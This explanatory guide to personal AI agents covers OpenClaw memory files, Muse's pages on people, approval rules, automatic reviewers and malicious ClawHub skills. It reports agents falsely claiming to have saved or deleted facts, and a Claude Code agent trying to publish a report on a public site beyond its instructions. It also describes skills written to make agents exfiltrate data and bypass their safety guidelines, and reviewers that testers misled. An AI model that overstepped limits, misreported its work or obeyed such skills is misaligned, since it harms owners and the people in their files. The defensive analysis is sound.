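OpenClaw's *Memory*, from July 2026, lists the default thresholds for the nightly pass as a score of at least 0.8, at least three recalls and at least three different queries. The allergy note narrowly passes. Its recency value halves every 14 days, so after another week without new searches that value would be 0.50 and the note's total score would be 0.782, which is too low. Candidates that came up in the first two phases also get a small bonus, which could raise a borderline score to 0.8.

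If the owner had mentioned the allergy once and it had never come up again, the note would have failed the query threshold, whatever its score. It would also have passed the default 30-day age limit for candidates well before the booking. Promoting notes by how often they prove useful favors a coffee order that comes up every morning over a sister's allergy that may matter twice a year. OpenClaw's standard instructions encourage the agent to record lasting facts as it works, so it might have saved the allergy anyway. But for anything that could hurt someone, the owner should explicitly ask the agent to remember it and then check the file.

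The harness checks each new MEMORY.md before it replaces the old one. The new version must keep at least three quarters of the existing entries, fit within the size limit and give the source of each new entry. If it fails, the harness usually just adds the new entries to the end of the old file. The harness also saves a copy of the previous version before each rewrite and records the changes in DREAMS.md.

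After a successful pass, the new entry might look like this:

`- Sister is allergic to nuts. Source: memory/2026-10-05.md#L4-L4 <!-- trigger: sister, nuts, birthday --> <!-- importance: 8 -->`

The harness compares each incoming message with the trigger phrases and can insert up to three matching entries next to the message. On November 20, the allergy is in the context window before the agent opens the restaurant's website, so the agent can add it to the booking.

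nexo-rs, a smaller open-source harness modeled partly on OpenClaw, makes different choices. nexo-rs' *Dreaming* lists the same weights except for conceptual richness, so they add up to only 0.94. Its default threshold is 0.35 instead of 0.8, and its sample output includes an entry with a score of 0.42. The two projects may calculate the signals differently, so an owner should not copy a threshold from one to the other. The basic nexo-rs pass uses no language model. It never merges two facts wrongly, but it also leaves every near-duplicate in place. An optional second pass goes much further than OpenClaw and lets an agent rewrite the memory files itself, with a saved version after each pass if the owner has turned on version tracking.

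### Facts that OpenClaw will not promote

The harness labels each entry in the index by its origin. An entry can come from the owner, from the agent's own work on the owner's messages, from system instructions such as heartbeat prompts, or from an untrusted source, such as a web page or another person's message in a group chat. OpenClaw never promotes untrusted entries, mainly to defend against memory poisoning, the planting of false or hostile content in an agent's notes.

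The rule also affects harmless facts. If the sister herself writes in the family group chat that she is allergic to nuts, the agent can save this in a daily note, but consolidation will leave it there unless the owner tells the agent about the allergy in her own words.

The same mechanism can make an agent seem to forget everything at once. After an agent reads a web page, OpenClaw treats whatever the agent writes as untrusted until the owner's next message. If the agent looks up a nut-free bakery and saves the address to MEMORY.md in the same turn, the whole file becomes untrusted, and the harness stops loading it automatically. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, editing the file by hand can have the same result. The harness doesn't register the edit, so the file no longer matches the harness's record the next time the agent changes it.

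### What memory tests measure

LongMemEval, a widely used test of long-term memory, gives a system a history of several chat sessions and then asks questions that can be answered only from that history. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used 500 LongMemEval cases to compare three ways of storing a conversation: the user's messages word for word, a list of key facts, and a one-sentence summary per session. They also hid made-up codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in the conversations and tried to get the model to reveal them.

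| What the memory stores | Correct answers, Gemma 3 12B | Correct answers, GPT-4o-mini | Codes revealed, Gemma 3 12B | Codes revealed, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | 57% | 59% | 73% | 70% |
| Key facts | 52% | 54% | 29% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 52% | 27% | 2% |

Storing only key facts lowered the share of correct answers by about five percentage points and prevented more than half of the leaks. This supports keeping a short file like MEMORY.md. However, the secret codes stayed safe mostly because the summaries left them out, and such summaries may also leave out details the user needs, such as the door code of a holiday apartment. Those details should stay in the daily notes, where keyword search can find them.

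Retrieving more text helps both the owner and the attacker. With full messages, retrieving six chunks instead of one raised Gemma's share of correct answers from 46% to 66%, but also raised the share of revealed codes from 47% to about 90%.

These scores don't indicate how often a current agent would remember the allergy. Both models are small and much weaker than those in current personal agents. The histories were short, with at most six summarized sessions, whereas a personal agent accumulates months of notes. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if its embedding was close enough to the expected answer's. Gemma got only 26% right with full messages on a second test, LoCoMo, so the choice of test affected the scores more than how the conversation was stored.

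Question-and-answer tests also don't measure the hardest part of the November booking, which is that the agent has to remember the sister's allergy without being asked about it. OpenClaw cites the TriggerBench benchmark, in which models remained almost perfect at recalling facts from long contexts but became much worse at remembering to do something when the occasion arose.

In OpenClaw, a standing intent is an instruction such as "when the party comes up, remind me to order flowers". The harness stores it in a database with keywords, checks every incoming message against them and inserts the reminder when they match. By default, a standing intent triggers at most three times, at least a day apart, and expires after 90 days. These limits suit a short-term reminder, but lasting information such as a lifelong allergy belongs in USER.md or MEMORY.md.

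### Common memory failures

Most memory failures look like carelessness by the agent, and the owner has to find out which part of the system caused them. The table lists common failures in OpenClaw.

| Failure | What the owner notices | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Stale fact | The agent keeps sending parcels to an old address, even after a correction | USER.md and MEMORY.md, for two versions of the same fact |
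| Wrong merge | The agent is sure that the brother has the nut allergy | The entry's source line, and the list of merges in DREAMS.md |
| Instruction lost in compaction | The agent follows a rule all morning and breaks it in the afternoon | `/status`, which counts compactions, and the transcript |
| MEMORY.md too long | Some facts in the file have no effect | `/context list`, which shows whether the harness cut the file short |
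| File marked untrusted | The agent seems to have forgotten everything, though the file looks fine | `openclaw doctor` |
| Keyword search only | A search for "nuts" finds the note, but one for "almonds" doesn't | `openclaw memory status --deep` |
| False confirmation | The agent reports that it saved or deleted something, but the file hasn't changed | The file itself |

The last failure was common enough that OpenClaw's version 2.0 notes listed a fix for false claims about saving and forgetting. Checking the file takes a few seconds and doesn't depend on the model's output being accurate.

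Stale facts often come from adding a correction below the old entry instead of replacing it. With both in the context window, the model may well use the old one. It's better to replace the entry, and to record when a fact will stop being true. Without the end date, the note "My sister is staying with us until Sunday, November 22" would mislead the agent next month. OpenClaw also recommends recording when a permission ends. A useful note also includes who gave the permission and what it covers.

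If the owner never set up a login for an embedding service, OpenClaw searches by keyword without showing an error message, so the problem can be hard to spot. If she chose a particular service and it stops working, the search tool reports a failure.

### Muse's files and its pages about other people

Muse's memory is organized much like OpenClaw's. In *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem and it sent me 6.8 GB*, James (2026) describes asking his agent in September to archive the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive. The archive included a SOUL.md, a USER.md, an AGENTS.md, a folder of dated notes, a folder named "dreams", and a MEMORY.md with a short list of facts, preferences and commitments.

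James reported the export to Meta because the archive contained internal files and SSH keys, which computers use to log in to one another. He hadn't established whether the keys worked. He was concerned that an ordinary chat request could send sensitive material out of the virtual machine. Meta has said access to the files is intentional and not a breach, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). David Singleton of Meta wrote that the company wants people to be able to see the notes Muse makes.

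The openness lets owners check what Muse has recorded about them. It also allowed outsiders to read the instructions for Muse's memory. TIME found that Muse updates its pages about the owner and the people in the owner's life every hour, using chats, messages and emails it has read. It also reviews the day's conversations every night. Its instructions are to infer the owner's unstated goals and work out which kinds of reminder are most effective, for example that a user responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

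The AI safety researcher Karan Joshi also extracted the instructions and shared them with WIRED. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* summarizes WIRED's report that Muse can create a page for each relative, friend or colleague, and even for people the owner follows online. The pages have sections for facts, shared history, things in common, unfinished business and ways to strengthen the relationship. TIME adds that the pages cover disputes and alliances within a group of friends. The instructions tell Muse to leave a section empty rather than invent a detail.

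Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said Muse remembers what matters most to its owner, including information about others that the owner chooses to share. The company gave the example of an invoice from a stranger who turns out to be the plumber who worked on the owner's bathroom. Meta also says it doesn't share the data with its advertising system or with other people's agents, although Muse does pass on lessons with names removed.

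The plumber example is a fair defense of remembering people at all. Any agent that handles someone's mail and calendar needs to know who the people in them are, and an OpenClaw agent's notes also contain a lot about other people. Muse goes further by making a page for everyone and looking for new material every hour, whether or not a task requires it. The sister with the nut allergy could have a page that combines her health, her address and an old argument about money, even if she has no Muse account. Meta describes controls such as deleting memories and disconnecting apps, but these are for the agent's owner.

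The instructions show what Muse is supposed to do, but the pages may contain much less in practice. When Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide asked her Muse what information it had about her, it had her job, where she lived and that her three children play soccer, but no names for anyone outside her household. She had connected few accounts, so owners who have given Muse their whole mailbox will probably have fuller pages. Owners can read the files in Muse's file browser.

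### Deleting a fact

Meta's spokesperson told TIME that owners can always tell Muse to forget specific things. But the message that mentioned the fact may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to point this out. An owner who asks Muse to forget her sister's allergy could therefore reasonably believe that it is gone everywhere. An agent that later rereads the old message can also learn the fact again.

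Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a system deletes only the original. In 50 cases, they removed one of their made-up codes from the stored messages but left the key-fact summaries unchanged. They could still recover the code in 21% of cases with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini, about the same as without deletion. When the system also rewrote the summaries, deleted them or blacked out the code, recovery fell to zero. The risk is probably higher than 21% for an allergy, because key-fact summaries often omit a random code but are meant to keep facts like allergies. A summary can also describe the allergy in other words, which the researchers' search for exact copies would have missed.

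OpenClaw's `memory forget` command removes copies by tracking which conversation an entry came from. It deletes the matching entries from MEMORY.md, the search index and the data waiting for consolidation. It also marks the conversation as forgotten, so the next nightly pass doesn't bring the facts back. The owner first runs the command with `--dry-run` to see what it would remove, because without that option it deletes immediately without asking for confirmation.

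The command selects whole conversations, so if the owner has the agent forget the one from October 5, she also loses the tracked entries about the cake and the guest list. If consolidation merged one of those entries with a fact from another conversation, she loses that fact too. Selecting the sister as a participant doesn't help much either, because it finds conversations the sister took part in but not those in which the owner talked about her.

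The original transcript remains, and deleting the session usually leaves an archived copy. Backups, handwritten notes, other agents' memories and paraphrases that the harness didn't track can also survive. To remove only the allergy, the owner can delete the line from MEMORY.md and USER.md herself and search the daily notes for "nuts", "allergic" and "almonds". She has to do this before the next nightly pass, which can put a note that still qualifies back into MEMORY.md. She may also want to tell the restaurant, which has the allergy in its booking system.

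## Giving the agent tools and deciding which actions need approval

An agent that remembers a nut allergy still needs a tool, such as email, to tell the restaurant about it. The owner decides which tools the agent gets and which actions it can take without asking her.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner writes to her agent on Telegram, "Tell the restaurant we'll be five on Saturday, not four." The steps below follow OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, and other harnesses work similarly.

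1. The gateway receives the message and puts it in a queue. It runs one turn at a time in each conversation, so two quick messages don't start two competing runs.
2. The harness assembles the context: its standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools, the memory files and the conversation so far.
3. The model outputs a tool call that searches the calendar for Saturday.
4. The harness checks the format of the call and whether the rules permit it. The owner lets the agent read her calendar freely, so the harness runs the search. It adds the result, a dinner booking with the restaurant's email address, to the context.
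5. The harness calls the model again with this longer context, and the model outputs a call that sends an email.
6. The owner's rules require approval for emails, so the harness shows her the draft and waits. She approves it, and the harness sends it.
7. The harness adds the result to the context and calls the model once more. The model writes a short confirmation and requests no further tools, which ends the run.

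The model can use the email tool because the harness gave it a definition in step 2. A short one looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the owner's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
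  }
}
```

The schema lists the fields that a call must contain and the type of each. The matching call in step 5 fills them in:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "bookings@restaurant.example",
    "subject": "Saturday's booking",
    "body": "We will be five people on Saturday, not four."
  }
}
```

The harness checks the call against the schema before running it, so a call without an address fails. But if the owner also has a lunch booking on Saturday and the model picks the wrong restaurant, the call still passes the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar mistake by Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. A user asked it to "cancel my job", and it chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

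When a tool fails, the harness usually returns the error as a result so that the model can try something else. *Agent Loop*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes this design. Trying again is harmless for a calendar search, but it could send an email twice if the first one went out just before the connection dropped. After a malformed tool call, OpenClaw therefore continues automatically only if no earlier failure in the run could have had side effects. If a run ends without an answer to the owner, the harness prompts the model to write one and report any unresolved failures.

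### The main kinds of tool

File tools read, search and change documents. A shell tool runs text commands and can do almost anything the computer can. An owner who removes the file-editing tool but keeps the shell gains little protection, because a one-line command can still delete a folder. A browser tool opens web pages, clicks and types. An app connector links the agent to a particular service, such as a mailbox or an accounting program.

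The agent can also give part of a job to a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with its own context window. If the sub-agent reads fifty hotel pages, for example, those pages stay out of the main conversation. But using a sub-agent can hide where an instruction came from. The sub-agent treats the main agent's instructions as the owner's, so a task the owner never requested looks authorized. In Claude Code, Anthropic handles this by checking the task when the main agent hands it over and checking the sub-agent's actions again when it returns its results.

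The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardizes how harnesses and tools exchange messages. A developer who wants a calendar to work with five harnesses can write one MCP server, where they might otherwise need five connectors. The server is a program that runs on the owner's computer or at the calendar company. Any harness that supports MCP can request a list of the server's tools, with definitions like the one above, and send calls in a fixed format.

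An MCP server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses these labels to help determine which calls need approval, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. But whoever wrote the server sets the labels, and the protocol can't verify them. If a server labels a deletion tool as read-only, a rule based on the labels will let it run without approval.

### App connectors and the browser

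Many jobs can go through either a connector or the browser. With a connector, the agent sends a booking service the date and number of guests in named fields and receives a confirmation or an error. In the browser, the model receives each page as text or a screenshot and picks a button to click. It may misread a date picker or run into an expired login, and a website redesign can break a routine that worked for months. The agent also can't always tell whether a click worked, so if the page freezes after "Confirm" and it clicks again, the owner may have two bookings.

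Connectors can do more damage in a single step than a browser can. A delete call with a badly chosen search term can empty a mail folder in a second, while the same mistake in a browser would take many clicks. But it's easier to give a connector narrow permissions. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers its agents for businesses, describes separate controls for reading and writing where the app supports them. In a logged-in browser, the agent can do everything the owner can do on the website, including changing the account settings.

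For these reasons, an owner should normally use a connector when a suitable one exists and keep the browser for other jobs. Websites are starting to offer an option between the two. In August 2026, OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare deployed WebMCP, which gives agents structured ways to operate within a website, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. An agent could use it to fill a shopping cart without finding the right button on a screenshot.

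### How the agent starts work by itself

By default, OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour if the owner connects it to Claude through an Anthropic account login. The harness then sends the model a fixed prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the prompt tells the model to follow a short checklist if one exists, not to revive tasks from earlier chats, and to reply NO_REPLY if nothing needs attention. The harness hides that reply from the owner. A new installation is therefore fairly quiet and doesn't go through the owner's mail every half hour.

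Regular work belongs in scheduled jobs, which OpenClaw calls automations. The owner might set one to review her inbox at seven every morning. Each job has its own timetable, off switch and history, so she can look up whether Tuesday's review ran. A line in the heartbeat checklist has none of these, so the checklist is better suited to small standing reminders. The agent can rewrite the checklist during a heartbeat.

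A run can also start when a long-running command ends or when another program calls a webhook, which is a web address for reporting events such as a customer paying an invoice. Owners can limit heartbeats to certain hours or turn off the timer by setting the interval to `0m`, but neither setting stops all of these events, so an agent may still send a message at 2 a.m. after its owner has turned off the heartbeat.

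A dot's proactive research is read-only, but different rules apply to scheduled tasks and to tasks triggered by an event in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. The dot may still save private notes from its research, according to OpenAI help pages quoted by Search Engine Journal. A mistaken note may influence later work, and at launch, owners couldn't view or edit individual notes.

### What a heartbeat costs

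Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. An agent with a heartbeat every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day. If each run sends the model 10,000 tokens of context, the heartbeats alone use 480,000 input tokens a day. The table uses $5 per million input tokens as an example price, since prices vary widely between models.

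| Setup | Runs per day | Input tokens per run | Input tokens per day | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 48 | 10,000 | 480,000 | $2.40 | $72 |
| Full conversation history | 48 | 100,000 | 4,800,000 | $24.00 | $720 |
| Fresh session each time | 48 | 5,000 | 240,000 | $1.20 | $36 |
| Fresh session, hourly from 8 a.m. to midnight | 16 | 5,000 | 80,000 | $0.40 | $12 |

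OpenClaw estimates that using a fresh session instead of the full conversation history reduces a run from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. Heartbeats run in the main conversation by default, so an owner who pays by the token should check the `isolatedSession` setting early on. Some providers charge less for text they have processed recently.

Every row is based on one model call per run. If the agent opens three emails one after another, the harness calls the model four times and resends the growing context each time, so a run that starts at 10,000 tokens uses more than 40,000 in total. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, but a quiet heartbeat produces only a few.

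The choice of model matters about as much as these settings. Every's *A proactive agent, by turns flashy and frustrating* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tokens cost roughly 60% less than Claude Fable tokens, so the same heartbeat would cost about two and a half times as much with Fable. OpenClaw owners can also use a cheaper model for heartbeats alone. But if the heartbeat shares the main conversation, the cheaper model can remain active for the owner's next message, and a long conversation may not fit into its context window. Running heartbeats in a fresh session also avoids these problems.

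Owners of consumer agents pay by subscription and experience the cost of running the agent as a usage limit. Conversations with a dot don't count toward the limit, but tasks it runs through Codex or ChatGPT Work do, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026).

### How often agents complete a job

No one seems to have published how often Muse, a dot or an OpenClaw agent completes an ordinary errand correctly. Most published success rates are for models on benchmarks, many of which test programming. OSWorld, in which a model operates programs on a simulated desktop, comes closer to an assistant's work. But its tasks have a clear end state, and a mistake doesn't cost anyone money or offend a client.

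An agent that rarely fails at a single step can also fail often at whole jobs. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error, it completes a 30-step booking in 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of cases. This estimate is pessimistic because agents do notice some of their errors. The chance of a mistake also grows when a job is repeated. An agent that gets a weekly grocery order right 95% of the time has only a 7% chance of making no mistakes in a year.

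An owner can test her own agent on the jobs she cares about. For example, she could have it draft invoices without sending them and count how many she has to correct. Ten correct drafts in a row are weak evidence, because an agent that gets one in ten wrong would still produce ten in a row 35% of the time. It would produce thirty in a row only about 4% of the time, so after thirty she has better grounds for letting it send routine invoices without her approval.

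### Approval rules in OpenClaw, Muse and dots

OpenClaw's approval system is for shell commands. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes: deny blocks all commands, allowlist permits chosen programs, ask checks with the owner, auto sends the request to an automatic reviewer first, and full runs all commands. In its May 2026 documentation, OpenClaw labeled its default of running commands without asking "YOLO".

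The owner also has to decide what an always-on agent should do when a command needs approval and nobody is available to give it, as can easily happen overnight. The `askFallback` setting controls this. The OpenClaw sample file sets it to "deny", so the job fails and the owner finds out in the morning. With "full", the command runs anyway, which defeats much of the purpose of requiring approval.

These approvals cover only shell commands, so they don't apply to an email sent through a connector. An owner who wants to approve emails in OpenClaw has to restrict the email tool separately, either by leaving it out or by using a plugin that intercepts tool calls and can block them.

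Muse asks for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something. Its rules describe actions that its owner would recognize, so the owner doesn't need to know which command or connector would carry them out. The Sentinel, the security process outside the agent's container, enforces the rules.

Dots start with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Owners can add Custom Rules to set which actions the dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. But changing an account password always requires the person, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026), and no Custom Rule can lift the read-only limit on proactive research. App permissions apply across dots, ChatGPT and Codex, Search Engine Journal notes, so an owner who lets Codex write to an app for a programming project has reason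 to check what her dot can now do there.

OpenClaw gives an expert the most control, but its defaults offer little protection to someone who never opens the settings. Muse or a dot is safer for that person, at least for approvals.

### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

With any product, an owner can sort actions by whether she can undo them, what they cost, and who else they affect. The rules in the last column are suggestions for a cautious owner with a new agent.

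| Action | Can the owner undo it? | Cost if it goes wrong | Who is affected | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tomorrow's calendar | Nothing changes | None | Owner | Alone |
| Draft a reply to a client | Yes | None | Owner | Alone |
| Fill a delivery cart for comparison | Yes | None until someone orders | Owner | Alone |
| Add a private reminder | Yes | Small | Owner | Alone |
| Place a $45 grocery order | For a short time | $45 | Owner | Alone, within a weekly limit |
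| Move a meeting with three colleagues | Partly, since the notices have gone out | Their time | Colleagues | Ask |
| Send an email to a client | No | Possibly the client | Client and owner | Ask |
| Pay a $640 permit fee | Rarely | $640 | Owner | Ask |
| Delete 400 old emails | Often, until the trash empties | A lost record | Owner and perhaps others | Ask, or archive them instead |
| Share a folder by public link | The link, but not copies that others made | Private information | Anyone named in the files | Ask |
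| Change an account password | Not if it locks her out | The account | Owner | Never |

Many jobs have a safe part and a risky part, and the agent can ask for approval between the two. In an example from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*, an agent called a dot fills carts at several delivery services, estimates taxes and tips, and sends the price comparison to its owner, who only has to choose a service.

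Limits on single actions can fail when the agent repeats an action. A rule that allows any purchase under $50 also allows twenty of them in an afternoon, so a spending limit should apply to the total over a week or a month. Similarly, moving one appointment is easy to reverse, but reorganizing a month of appointments may take an evening to repair.

A vague request shouldn't count as permission for everything that might fulfill it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's automatic reviewer is instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order, and a request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code) as too vague to permit a mass deletion. A personal agent needs the same caution when asked to "sort out my subscriptions". Current models can be inventive about reaching a goal. After two days with Claude Fable 5, the programmer Simon Willison wrote *Claude Fable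 is relentlessly proactive* (2026), in which his example was an unwanted scrollbar on a web page.

### How people respond to too many prompts

Requiring approval for every action is less safe than it looks, because people soon stop reading the prompts. The best data come from programmers using Claude Code, who approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence that they have stopped reading, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

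A more informative experiment had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and many owners would check a payment from their own account more carefully. Anthropic also published the study to promote an alternative to manual approval. But the stakes stayed the same throughout a session, so low stakes can't easily explain why testers caught less as it went on. Part of the decline may come from people who clicked through quickly, since they would reach 50 prompts sooner than careful readers.

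People may stop paying attention to approval prompts because nearly all the requests are acceptable. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. In manual mode, 720 of them would have interrupted the user for approval. An automatic reviewer refused seven. A person answering all 720 prompts would have seen about a hundred acceptable requests for each one the reviewer refused.

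Frequent approval prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many had also written rules that allow any command beginning with `python`. This allows more than it appears to, because a Python command can delete or upload files. Trębacz and colleagues found the same rule among a sizable minority of users at OpenAI. Someone using a personal agent could make a similar mistake by tapping "always allow" on an email to their sister and thereby permitting emails to everyone.

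People consider a request more carefully when the decision matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This must be partly because plans are more often a matter of taste, but the gap still suggests asking about fewer, larger decisions. An agent with 27 refunds to issue could show the owner one list with the names, amounts and total, and ask again only if something on the list changes.

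The prompt should also show the actual recipient, amount and text from the tool call, because the model's description of the action can be wrong in the same way as the action. If the model has confused two restaurants, its summary will probably read "email the restaurant about Saturday", and the user can spot the mistake only from the address.

### Letting a second model review the actions

An automatic reviewer is a model that approves or refuses actions in the owner's place. The one in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could make a dangerous action seem authorized. It also withholds the contents of web pages and files, which might contain hostile instructions. A fast check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about what was flagged. After a refusal, the agent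 receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode asks the user to step in.

In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It also stopped an agent inside Anthropic that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A personal agent could make the same mistake by trying to publish a tax return that is too large to email.

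The reviewer does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test with 52 real cases of Claude Code overstepping its instructions, the reviewer let 17% through. It usually recognized the risk but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The fast check alone missed only 6.6% of these cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for the full process.

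Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overstepping, but they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee, because testers misled it.

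Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026 and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. But nearly all the published tests are about programming, where dangerous commands often have a recognizable form and saved versions can undo many mistakes. An email that reveals a surprise party looks like any other email, so a reviewer can catch it only if the messages it receives still include the owner's instruction to keep the party secret.

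Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who uses auto mode for all of his own coding because "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." He makes an exception for actions that affect others. When the agent reviews another team's code on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and reads each review before it goes out. The closest equivalent for the owner of a personal agent is to let the reviewer handle files and research but keep approving messages to other people herself.

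## Checking an add-on skill before installing it

An owner can teach her agent a new task by adding a skill, and many skills come from strangers through public marketplaces. In early 2026, security companies found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw.

### What a skill contains

Each skill's folder has a main file called SKILL.md. One for making shopping lists might look like this:

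```
---
name: recipe-to-list
description: Turns a recipe into a shopping list and marks ingredients with nuts.
---
1. Read the recipe the owner has chosen.
2. Run scripts/scale.py to adjust the amounts to the number of guests.
3. Mark every ingredient that appears in references/nuts.md.
4. Save the list in the shopping folder.
```

The lines at the top are the metadata, and the numbered steps are the instructions. The folder also holds the script that adjusts the amounts and a reference file listing foods that contain nuts.

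The harness loads a skill in three stages, a design that *SkillProbe* (2026) calls progressive disclosure. At first, the context window contains only each skill's metadata. If the owner asks for a shopping list, the model finds the skill with a matching description and loads the rest of its SKILL.md. It opens the skill's other files only when the instructions call for them. This keeps most of the text out of the context window. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median SKILL.md among skills that ClawHub rates clean has about 4,000 characters. That is very roughly 1,000 tokens, so with fifty skills, loading every SKILL.md in full would add some 50,000 tokens to each call.

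A skill's instructions can be as dangerous as a program because the model can carry them out with its tools. For example, a skill for handling invoices might tell the agent to send a copy of each invoice to an outside address for safekeeping. A virus scanner would find no malicious code, but an agent with email access may well send the invoices. Ordinary emails and web pages can also contain hostile instructions, but the owner installs a skill so that the agent will follow it.

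A skill can use whatever access the agent already has. Its author can list tools under `allowed-tools` in the metadata, but in at least one major agent, this only removes the approval prompts for those tools and leaves all others available, as Pandey, Singh and colleagues explain in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026). They scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found signs that half could run shell commands.

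### ClawHub and the audits of 2026

In February 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub by submitting a SKILL.md file, according to the security company Snyk (2026). No one had to review the skill before an owner copied it into her agent's skills folder. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the marketplace grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. More than three quarters of them had no stars or comments, so other users' opinions rarely help an owner choose.

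In January, Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco tested a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" with OpenClaw. The skill contained instructions for the agent to send data to a server controlled by the skill's author, without the owner noticing, and to bypass its own safety guidelines. Cisco's scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical. The skill had reached first place in the marketplace through an inflated ranking. The article also announced the scanner, which gave Cisco a reason to emphasize the problems, but the behavior it describes is serious.

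The security company Koi (2026) then examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Most were disguised as useful tools, such as video summarizers or cryptocurrency trackers, with instructions for the owner to install another program first. On Macs, that program stole saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats, documents and SSH keys.

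Snyk also looked for careless mistakes and found that 10.9% of ClawHub skills contained passwords or access keys, many probably left in by accident. The table also includes *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit, and two later scans.

| Audit | Skills examined | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious (12%) | A researcher checked every finding |
| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 malicious (8%) | Continued scanning |
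| Snyk, February 5 | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 malicious (2%), 534 with a critical flaw, 1,467 with any flaw | Automatic scan; people confirmed the 76 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 likely malicious (2%) | Comparison with a standard list of AI security risks |
| Koc and colleagues, May 31 | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious | ClawHub's automatic verdict |
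| Pandey and colleagues, July–August | 6,309 on ClawHub and skillsmp | 206 malicious (3%), 132 suspicious | A model read the files and scored them |

The identical counts of 206 appear to be a coincidence.

### Why the counts disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Snyk's headline refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads", but in the article this is the number of skills with any security flaw. Another common figure, that 26% of skills are vulnerable, comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which studied 31,132 skills from two other marketplaces in December 2025. Cisco quoted the figure, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) later credited it to Cisco. The 26% includes skills with honest mistakes as well as malware, and none of the skills studied came from ClawHub.

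ClawHub also grew so fast that the percentage of malicious skills means little without a date. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious skills, roughly 20% of those listed, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) gives the same percentage for just over 800. These figures imply that ClawHub listed about 5,900 skills at one count and 4,000 at the other, but by February 16 it listed more than 10,700. By the time of the May scan, ClawHub had been blocking malicious uploads for months.

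The number of malicious skills also depends heavily on a few busy attackers. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the 1,184 came from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Snyk counts each republished copy separately, but its total of 76 is still a minimum. According to its *Technical Report* (2026), the team didn't have time to review every skill its scanner had flagged.

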